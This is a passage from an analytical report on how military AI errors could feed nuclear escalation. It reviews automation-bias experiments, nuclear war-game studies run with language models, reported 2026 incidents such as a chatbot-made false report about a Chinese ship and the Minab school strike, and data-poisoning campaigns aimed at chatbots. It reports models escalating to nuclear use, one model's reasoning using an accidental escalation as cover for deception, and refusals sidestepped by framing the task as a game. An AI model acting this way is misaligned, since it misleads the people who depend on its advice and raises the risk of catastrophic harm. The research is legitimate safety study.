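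Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0–21.3%). The intervals do not overlap. The study's lower rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.

West Point's training in AI and in high-stakes decisions may explain the difference, but the study could not isolate its effect. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right compared with 52% for the civilians. They also took the test three years after the civilians, in 2025, when chatbots had become familiar. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, which makes these explanations less likely but does not rule out others. Fewer than half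 of the invited cadets volunteered.

Kahn and colleagues also looked for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. They found it in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds with AI advice and 45.1% of the civilians'. These figures are hard to interpret. Only about half of the advice was correct, so they would mean that participants rejected correct advice roughly nine times in ten. The count probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Similarly, the rates for following wrong advice may be too low, because some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI and could not switch to it.

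Rejecting a correct output can be as deadly as accepting a wrong one. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew did not believe it. Patriot crews made the opposite mistake in 2003, when they accepted wrong outputs and shot down friendly aircraft. Training officers only to distrust software would make them less likely to accept wrong outputs but more likely to reject correct ones.

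The aircraft task most resembles the first step of an indirect pathway, where an analyst can compare a model's label with the image. But cadets are not experienced analysts, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The task also could not reveal errors of omission, in which people overlook a threat because the software raised no alarm. The 8% rate is a poor guide to how often an error would mislead advisers further along the pathway. The cadets could see the evidence and knew that the advice came from an AI, and those advisers may have neither advantage.

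### Warnings, explanations and time pressure

The two studies described sources as either well tested or "still undergoing testing", which is a mild warning. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as well tested, whether it was a human or an AI. The young civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. In the full sample of 9,000, calling an AI well tested raised the chance of a change by only 1.7 percentage points. A warning label may therefore help mainly people who have learned what testing means.

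The warning's effect also depended on whether the source was a human or an AI. Horowitz and Kahn found that people followed a well-tested human slightly more often than a well-tested AI, but an untested AI more often than an untested human. They suggest the public may expect even an unfinished algorithm to do better than a poorly trained person.

Neither study can isolate the effect of time pressure, because the researchers made the pictures harder to identify by both shortening the time and hiding more of the aircraft. Together, these changes raised the chance of following AI advice by about 3.5 points. Comparing seven seconds with ten is also a weak test of what happens when a staff has ten minutes instead of an hour.

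The experiments did not test explanations either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about a system's output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This is a problem for any plan that relies on a model to explain its own assessment to a busy official.

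More accurate software can also make people less careful. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues also cite, people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose one model is wrong in 10% of cases and analysts miss a fifth of its errors, so that 2% of its outputs are undetected errors. If a better model is wrong in 2% of cases, but analysts trust it more and miss three fifths of its errors, the share of undetected errors falls only to 1.2%, even though the model makes a fifth as many errors.

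The better model is safer against accidental errors. But when an adversary can cause an error at a time of their choosing, the risk depends only on whether analysts notice it, and the chance that they miss it rises from 20% to 60% with the better model.

### What experts expect leaders to do

Choosing how to respond to an attack resembles a leader's problem more than identifying an aircraft does. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, examined such choices with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. For *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) drew on documents, interviews and a closed workshop of policy experts and scholars, then wrote several scenarios of future war.

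Workshop participants considered a hypothetical attack in the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones. They ranked possible responses by how likely each was to escalate the conflict. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare (such as jamming), followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. Another option was a nuclear weapon designed to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, which participants considered highly escalatory and politically unacceptable for NATO to use over its own territory.

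Kunertova concludes that the use of AI in an attack neither raises nor lowers the nuclear threshold by itself. Leaders would respond instead to the choice of target, the physical damage and the number of casualties. If they respond to what they think was hit, a false report that a drone hit a nuclear base could affect their decisions much more than whether a human or an algorithm flew it.

Kunertova also expects AI to leave more room for human error and miscalculation. One reason is that noisy data could overload decision-support systems and give commanders a less clear picture of events. Another is that complex systems fail in ways that look like foreign interference. A government that mistook a software fault for an enemy cyberattack might retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

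This was a structured discussion, not a controlled war game. Participants knew that an attack had taken place and that it involved AI, and nobody secretly gave some of them false information to see whether their choices changed. No comparison group faced the same attack without AI, so the finding about the nuclear threshold rests on the experts' opinions. Those opinions, given in a seminar, may differ from what leaders would do with casualties mounting and their intelligence agencies urging them to act.

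### Language models in command of a nuclear crisis

Researchers can run a simulated crisis many more times if language models make the decisions instead of people. This work grew quickly after two studies from 2024, which *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises. Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries and found that most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they shifted when details of the scenario changed.

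In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

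At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on the other country's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

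GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when it faced a deadline. It lost all four of its games without one, usually after choosing restraint while its opponent escalated. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, and its typical peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to a level beyond threatening a strategic attack. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change. The four games without a deadline are also a small sample.

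If the effect is real, it suggests one way bad intelligence could influence a model that advises a leader. A report that an enemy will attack on Tuesday creates a deadline, even if the report is false. Payne did not test false deadlines, but they would be easy to add to a game like this one.

The games included occasional accidents, in which the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Its opponent saw the action and had to guess the intention. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began when an accident escalated GPT-5.2's choice, which was a final nuclear warning in one game and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose the third deliberately.

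A state would be in a similar position to these opponents if an enemy bombed its early-warning radar by mistake. The side that had the accident did not always try to correct the impression it had given. In one game, Claude's written reasoning treated its accidental escalation as useful cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. However, the accidents changed actions, not the reports the models based their decisions on, so they test only the last part of an indirect pathway.

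The high rate of nuclear use is weak evidence about how people would behave. Payne gave the models fictional countries, risk-tolerant leaders and a contest to win, and in some scenarios told them that an opportunity might not come again. No human players faced the same situations. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what they know of human reasoning. He also points out that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The more realistic concern is a model that drafts options for a human staff, and his games included no such staff.

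### How much the results depend on the instructions

Two later studies show how easily the set-up can change the result, though neither repeated Payne's games. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, reduced a crisis to a single choice. Nine models advised a country that could destroy its opponent with nuclear weapons without facing retaliation. The instructions included the leaders' expectation that they would win but did not mention civilians or ethics. Several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the task as a move in an academic game.

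In one version, the country was already winning and had no need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended a launch in 40% of 30 runs in English, but in none of 30 runs in Japanese. Touchent then added an instruction specifying the language for all the analysis. With the English prompt, the launch rate rose to 93% when the analysis was in English, but was 37% when it was in Japanese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch in most runs in every language.

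The rise from 40% to 93% may matter more to a military buyer than the effect of Japanese, to which the paper gave more attention. The added instruction did not mention war or strategy. A contractor could add a similar sentence to a planning tool for convenience, without anyone suspecting that it would affect the tool's advice about force.

Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. In those 76, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model advised and added sentences to some versions. Each model answered every version five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers across all the topics.

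The models recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of their answers about escalation, but nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Averaged across the models, this combined rate was 31% when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be appropriate, since nuclear-armed states have different policies, and the study had no way to judge which answers were right.

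GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, with very different results:

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Advise a country that can launch without retaliation | Recommended a launch in 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power against a nuclear-armed rival over many turns | Reached tactical nuclear use or a higher level in 64% of games |
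| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a short crisis scenario | Recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers |

These numbers show that a result from one set-up can't predict what GPT-5.2 would recommend inside a real planning tool with its own instructions and documents. None of them measures the model's general tendency to use nuclear weapons.

Models also gave different answers when asked the same question again. In Jensen and colleagues' study, all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others; for DeepSeek's model, this happened on 42%. A planner who asks once gets one confident answer and no sign that a second run might differ. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

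One part of the study comes close to testing the effect of flawed information. Some versions of the scenarios added a sentence stating that the country's survival was at risk and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These additions significantly increased nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. A mistaken intelligence assessment could introduce the same claim about survival into a real planning tool. But the added text also suggested a nuclear strike, so the study cannot show the effect of the survival claim alone.

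The multiple-choice format leaves out much of what advisers do, such as asking for more evidence or consulting allies. When the researchers added a "none of the above" option to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation. The models had no way to question whether the scenario was true, which is the most useful thing an adviser could do with a false report.

### The missing test of the full chain

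None of these studies followed an error from a corrupted intelligence or conventional system to a nuclear choice. Each tested a part of the chain:

| Study | What was flawed | Who decided | Was there a nuclear choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Some of the advice about an aircraft | Members of the public | No |
| Kahn and colleagues | Some of the advice about an aircraft | Cadets and young civilians | No |
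| Kunertova | Nothing | Experts in discussion | Yes |
| Payne | Some actions, by accident | Language models | Yes |
| Touchent | Nothing | Language models | Yes |
| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing | Language models | Yes |

None of the studies with human participants tested how people respond to a false claim when they don't know that an AI produced it. In June 2025, SIPRI researchers described the ways military AI could affect nuclear escalation, even when it is used outside nuclear systems, as "relatively underexplored".

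Researchers cannot fill this gap by testing each step separately and multiplying the results, because what each person can see depends on what the people before them left out. Suppose an error has to get past five people, and each would catch it half the time if they could see the original image. The error would reach the leader about 3% of the time if all five saw the image, but about 41% of the time if only the first person saw it and each of the other four passed the error on 95% of the time.

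A full test would therefore need a chain of real teams. Serving analysts would receive images and model outputs and write reports, which a second team would merge with other intelligence. Advisers would brief a former senior official playing the leader, who could order more surveillance, call the adversary, raise the alert level or consider nuclear options. Each team would see only what the previous one sent. A separate team would play the adversary and react to any change in alert level.

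The organisers would plant one error at the start, such as fuel trucks that a model has labelled as missile launchers. They would compare at least four versions of the exercise:

- The model correctly identifies the trucks.
- The model mislabels the trucks, and every report says that an AI made the identification.
- The model mislabels the trucks, and that information disappears after the first report.
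- A human analyst makes the same mistake, to show whether AI makes any difference.

A fifth version, in which the launchers are real, would be just as important, because without it a team that dismissed every warning would score best. In every version, participants would have to believe they were testing ordinary crisis procedures, because they would look for AI errors if they knew the exercise was about them. The organisers would tell them the truth afterwards. The staff running each game should not know which version it was.

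At every step, the researchers would record whether the false claim was passed on, whether its confidence score and source were included, and how likely each person thought an attack was. The main outcome should be a change in alert level, because nuclear use would probably be too rare to measure. If the error raised the share of games with a heightened alert from 10% to 30%, about 62 games of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it raised nuclear use from 1% to 3%, the same chance of detection would require about 770 games of each version. With ten players per game, comparing two versions would take about 1,240 people in the first case and more than 15,000 in the second.

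A cheap pilot study could have language models play the staff and repeat the exercise thousands of times to find where caveats tend to disappear. This would test how errors pass from one program to another, but not whether a tired analyst opens the image or a frightened leader asks for the source. A government could run the exercise with its own staff, tools and classified procedures. The results would be more realistic, but outsiders might never see them.

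## Reported AI errors and falsified data in recent conflicts

Press reports on the 2026 war between the United States and Iran describe two serious mistakes in which military AI played some part. American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst wrote with a chatbot's help. American missiles hit an Iranian school that a targeting database still listed as a military site. No public account connects either mistake to a nuclear decision. But serving officers and analysts failed to catch either one in wartime, and no published experiment has tested people under that kind of pressure.

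### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September. They wrote that a report had circulated across the US military that spring, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim caused immediate alarm, and the military made plans to intercept the ship.

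Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest (its cargo list), and the error began when a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which retells CNN's account, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo.

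The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. The reformatting may have done as much harm as the original mistake. Readers can see where an answer in a chat window came from, but commanders who received the same claim in the usual format treated it as ordinary intelligence. Officials learned of the chatbot's role only when they examined the report closely, which suggests that the report had no obvious label disclosing it.

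The mixture of public and secret sources could also have made the claim look stronger than it was. If the report cited both, a reader might have thought that two kinds of evidence supported the identification, when it came from a single chatbot answer. This common-source error is only a possibility, because nobody has published the report or described its citations.

Military aircraft took off and armed personnel got ready to board. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials rechecked the report, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

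A human review of the evidence behind the report caught the error. Nobody has explained publicly what prompted the review. If commanders always review the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the same procedure should catch other errors of this kind. But the review may have happened only because one officer found the claim odd, in which case the outcome depended on that officer, much as the American response to Able Archer depended on Perroots. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that it is also unclear which checks the report had already passed and whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had made a mistake.

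The officials also had time, since cargo ships are slow and the military could postpone the boarding, while Patriot crews in 2003 had a minute or less to question a wrong classification.

It is also unclear what happened to the report afterwards. A false claim can remain in databases and summaries after an operation based on it is cancelled. In the Curveball case, the Defense Intelligence Agency labelled a source a fabricator but left his report in circulation. The false report of nuclear components on a ship near Iran could similarly have remained in use as evidence about Iran's nuclear programme, though no account indicates that it did.

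### How reliable the ship story is

The story rests on four anonymous sources, and some details rest on fewer. According to Hindustan Times, all four described the move to intercept the ship, but only two described preparations to board it. Ynet attributes both details to all four. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". Most later articles repeat CNN's account, so they do not independently confirm it.

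CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so it is unclear what kind of error the phrase "entirely false" describes. Many industrial goods, such as vacuum pumps and special steels, have both civilian and nuclear uses, and the chatbot may have mistaken a real pump for a weapons component, which a specialist could correct. It may instead have invented an item, an error that anyone could find by reading the manifest.

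CNN also couldn't determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. Without knowing which model was used, outsiders can't judge whether a newer one would have avoided the mistake. They also can't rule out that the source data was false, but no account suggests that anyone planted false data.

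The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose article The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). AFP noted that CNN had not given the ship's destination. Although the false report was about nuclear components, it influenced a decision about whether to board a merchant ship, and none of these articles mentions American or Chinese nuclear forces being involved.

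CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before but gave no public details. One said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." The sources also said the armed forces had no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when choosing targets.

Even a very low error rate could produce many false reports. TechRadar cites the Pentagon's figures for GenAI.mil, the platform that gives its staff access to commercial models. More than 1.3 million people used it within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If one prompt in a million led somebody to pass on a serious falsehood, there would be tens of false reports in those five months. That rate is only an illustration. It is not known whether the analyst used this platform.

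### The response in Congress

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations soon after CNN's story appeared. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They wanted inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to information about the ship incident and the school strike.

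The senators cited public reports and referred to a "potential AI-hallucination", so their letter does not independently confirm that the incident happened as CNN described. They also wrote that agencies should not distribute any intelligence product that contains AI-generated errors, especially one that might lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed adversary. Agencies could not guarantee this, given the hallucination rates researchers have measured, but they could require someone to check each claim before they distribute a product.

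Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited both incidents when they asked the White House for a briefing by 11 November. Their request was mainly about President Trump's own use of chatbots. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they pointed to public reports that he spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. He reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro.

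If those reports are accurate, a chatbot's answer can reach a president without passing through any analyst or adviser. Caveats could not be lost in intermediate reports, but no colleague would question the answer either. The reported question was about how people would behave, which is much harder for a model to judge reliably than the contents of an image. The question was not about nuclear weapons, and the letter does not show that the answer influenced the operation against Maduro.

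### The Minab school strike

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. Most of what the public knows about its findings comes from Bloomberg, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

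The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. The main American targeting database still classified the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

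An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting its entry. Planners therefore used the wrong information even though the United States had the correct information on record.

The published accounts of the satellite images are hard to reconcile. The New York Times found that targeting staff had relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school, but the commercial images from 2018, which were older, did show it. The military's images may have been older than reported, or less clear. The full investigation might settle this, but the Pentagon has not released it.

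The AI system in this case was Maven, made by the company Palantir. It combines intelligence and target data from more than 150 inputs for commanders. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing and checking a proposed list of targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of that work in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and no member of those teams had reviewed the Minab site.

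Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. Maven did not flag the school. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. None of the reports describes a malfunction.

This was an error of omission, a kind that the aircraft-identification experiments could not test. The officials said people at Central Command took the lack of a warning as evidence that the intelligence was sound. Palantir later added tools to Maven that recheck intelligence and check for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies, so the entry for the school may not have been the only one with problems.

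### How much of the Minab error was due to AI

Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed the mistake on humans. Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. He said that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

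Other evidence also points to human failures. According to Air Force Times, CNN's sources said Central Command had produced the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. CNN separately reported that commanders had ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date, according to a Russian-language summary by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026).

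These findings fit Bloomberg's account better than the argument over humans and AI suggests. People failed to update the database and trusted Maven to do a check it was not doing. Maven contributed by speeding up the process and, apparently, by making some staff feel safer about the speed. A slower process would have started with the same wrong entry but given staff more time to look at a recent photograph.

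In May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Intelligence officers had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office but got its location wrong, and the databases meant to prevent such strikes still listed the embassy at its old address. They made this mistake without modern AI and in a much slower campaign than recent ones, so more time to check targets might not be enough to prevent similar errors.

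Outdated data matters more when a military uses it to choose many targets quickly. If one entry in 200 were as wrong as the one for Minab, a list of 1,000 targets would contain five such errors. In a war with Russia or China, one of those errors could involve a communications site or radar that also serves nuclear forces. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which reportedly supplied the outdated data on the school, also stores the vulnerability numbers that nuclear planners use. None of the Minab reports says that those numbers are wrong, but the agency must also keep them current.

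Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September 2026 a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The finding concerns legal responsibility and does not settle what part AI played. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in October people familiar with the Pentagon's plans told Bloomberg that officials intended to withhold their own report at least until after the midterm elections. Officials said the work had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon publicly maintained that the investigation was still under way. Bills in both houses of Congress included provisions to force the report's release.

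### Data as a military target

An enemy could deliberately try to cause errors like those in the ship incident and the school strike, although neither, as reported, involved enemy tampering. *The Data Is the Target* (Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco, November 2026) argues that armed forces will increasingly attack the data that AI systems learn from and analyse, and the cables, networks and data centres that carry and process it. It lists the United States, Russia, China and Israel among the countries adopting AI for military decisions, and mentions a report that Iran used commercial models to find American bases.

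*The Data Is the Target*, a reprint in Homeland Security News Wire, describes a trade-off in adding data to military decision-support systems. These systems generally work better with more data, so armed forces have reason to combine their own sensor data and secret intelligence with commercial and public information. But each additional source gives an adversary another place to insert something false, and AI makes forged documents and synthetic images cheaper to produce.

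Bresnick and Probasco also warn that corrupted data could do more damage than the attacker intended. A state might corrupt data to make an enemy's targeting system miss, but cause it to hit civilians instead. If the misdirected strike hit equipment that also serves nuclear forces, the state that planted the data would have helped cause the strike, and the state that fired might never find that out.

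The paper uses the Chinese ship as an example of the risks of combining sources. The case supports that part of the argument, since the chatbot had access to both public and secret information, but it is not evidence of an attack on data. The paper also describes the suspected nuclear components as being on their way to Iran, a detail that AFP did not find in CNN's report.

Kunertova takes a more moderate position in the Atlantic Council study. She argues that AI adds no new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, but that the consequences become more serious once commanders depend on AI to understand events and decide what to do. The two positions are largely compatible, since on both views the harm would grow as commanders depend more on AI.

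### False positions at sea

Ships report their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which governments created to prevent collisions. Anyone who can inject false messages into the network can make a ship appear where it isn't. In June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in Crimea. Webcams showed both ships still in port in Odesa, Ukraine.

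A few days later, HMS Defender did sail close to Crimea, and Russia said it had fired warning shots. No public evidence connects the false tracks to that encounter, but they had placed a warship from one nuclear-armed state beside a major base of another shortly before it. A program that relied on AIS alone would have treated the false approach as real, but the webcams, a radar or a satellite image could have corrected the error.

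Interference with satellite navigation can create a similar problem without forged messages, because a ship whose receiver is misled by false signals broadcasts the wrong position itself. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, interference disrupted the navigation of hundreds of ships in and around the Gulf. Some of the resulting errors are easy to spot, such as a tanker appearing on land. A false position a few kilometres away in open water is harder to notice, and could show a ship on the wrong side of a maritime boundary.

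### Fabricated videos and websites

In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft. During the fighting, a fabricated video spread online that showed Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting that his country had lost two jets. Social media users also presented video game clips as real combat. There is no public evidence that either government based a military decision on this material. But missile flight times between the two countries are short, which would leave little time to investigate a false statement about an attack.

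In a talk reported by SC Media's *'The Flip'*, the retired American general Mary O'Brien cited research by Cyabra, a company that tracks disinformation, which had identified 37,000 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated content in the first week of escalation in the Iran war. The content had 145 million views. O'Brien advises Cyabra, which sells services to counter such material, so other researchers would need to confirm the count. The count also does not show how many of the items reached an intelligence analyst or a military AI system.

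O'Brien said that integrity, in computer security, means that nobody has altered a file and has "never meant true". A forged document that arrives intact therefore passes every integrity check.

She also gave an example of why agencies keep using public sources. In Kabul in 2014, after an explosion near her base, she used a Twitter feed to find the location, identify the vehicle and get early casualty estimates while official channels still had nothing. But if an adversary could fabricate a similar feed today, a commander relying on it would get false information just as quickly.

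Some falsified material appears to be aimed at chatbots. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites research published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. The research describes a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cited websites connected to the network.

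This is evidence that the material can reach chatbots, but a chatbot may cite a page to reject its claim, and different questions could give different results. The finding is still relevant to intelligence work because Pentagon staff also use commercial models. None of this research shows that an analyst has put a claim from the Pravda network into a report.

### From observed errors to nuclear consequences

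The ship incident could have led to a nuclear crisis only if American forces had boarded the ship, China had responded with force, and the fighting had spread until one government feared for its nuclear forces or its survival. The Belgrade bombing is a reason to doubt that boarding the ship would have led quickly to the later steps. After the bombing killed three people, China suspended military contacts with the United States and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings, but neither government moved towards war.

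That comparison is limited because the United States was already fighting in the region in 2026, and a boarding would have brought armed Americans face to face with a Chinese crew. China's military is also much stronger than it was in 1999. "Almost started a war" is one source's opinion about how China would have responded, and nobody can test it because the boarding never happened.

Deliberate falsification of positions, videos and websites is well documented, but none of the cases described here shows that it misled a military AI system, let alone a leader considering nuclear weapons. Such deception may be difficult or rare. Armed forces may also keep successful cases secret, or the victims may not have noticed them.

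The public record of accidental errors also depends on which ones get publicity. Journalists learned about the ship because officials caught the mistake and some of them talked, and about the school because the missiles killed children in a place that outsiders could examine. A false estimate of an adversary's readiness might leave no visible damage, and if nobody checked the original evidence, the estimate would stay on file as an ordinary intelligence report.

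## What laws and agreements cover, and why indirect pathways are harder to govern

No treaty limits how a nuclear-armed state may use AI in NC3, or in the intelligence and conventional systems that supply NC3 with information. Governments have made political statements and the UN General Assembly has passed resolutions, but neither is legally binding. Nearly all of these texts deal with NC3 or the final decision to use nuclear weapons. If a model mistook fuel trucks for missile launchers in a satellite image, the false report could reach a leader without any government breaking a commitment.

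### Informing, executing and deciding

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest commitment in 2022, in a working paper submitted to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The paper does not mention AI, as Shanahan points out, so the promise covers automation of any kind.

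The word "informing" extends the promise of human control to at least some of the information that leaders receive, but only if the action is "critical". When a model labels six vehicles on a road, nobody knows whether the label will matter to a nuclear decision. By the time an adviser repeats it to the president, it is too late to put a human in control of the labelling. A government could also claim to have kept the promise because an analyst copied the label into a report, a supervisor read the report and an adviser presented it, even if none of them opened the image.

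On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that their countries should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China has agreed to this statement but not to the 2022 paper, which covers much more. A leader who personally ordered a nuclear strike because of a false AI-written assessment would still comply with the 2024 statement. The statement also does not cover changes of alert, since putting bombers on alert is not a decision to use their weapons. Even the 2022 paper may not cover a mistaken alert, because its promise concerns decisions on nuclear "employment".

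Governments also disagree about what human control means. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI study, found broad support for human control of nuclear decisions but no clear definition of which actions it includes. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) had found similar ambiguity among experts from the five NPT-recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). All five endorsed keeping "humans in the loop", but it was unclear how far they meant the same thing.

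Since 2022, the broader wording has been dropped from one international document and included in another. The United States put it in the original draft of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of principles that other governments can endorse. Shanahan notes that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons or NC3. The wording returned in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from the 2024 summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM). Su and colleagues list France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the states that endorsed the Blueprint. Pakistan's endorsement added a fourth nuclear-armed state to the original three.

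The US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 declares it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It lists the functioning of the weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires positive human action. These safeguards protect an order after the president gives it, but they do little to protect the information that reaches the president.

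According to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), India's representative told a UN committee in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". This wording is close to that of the Biden–Xi statement. The representative also said that AI in nuclear command and control raised "real questions", but he did not propose a rule for the systems that supply it with information.

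### The UN resolution on AI in nuclear command

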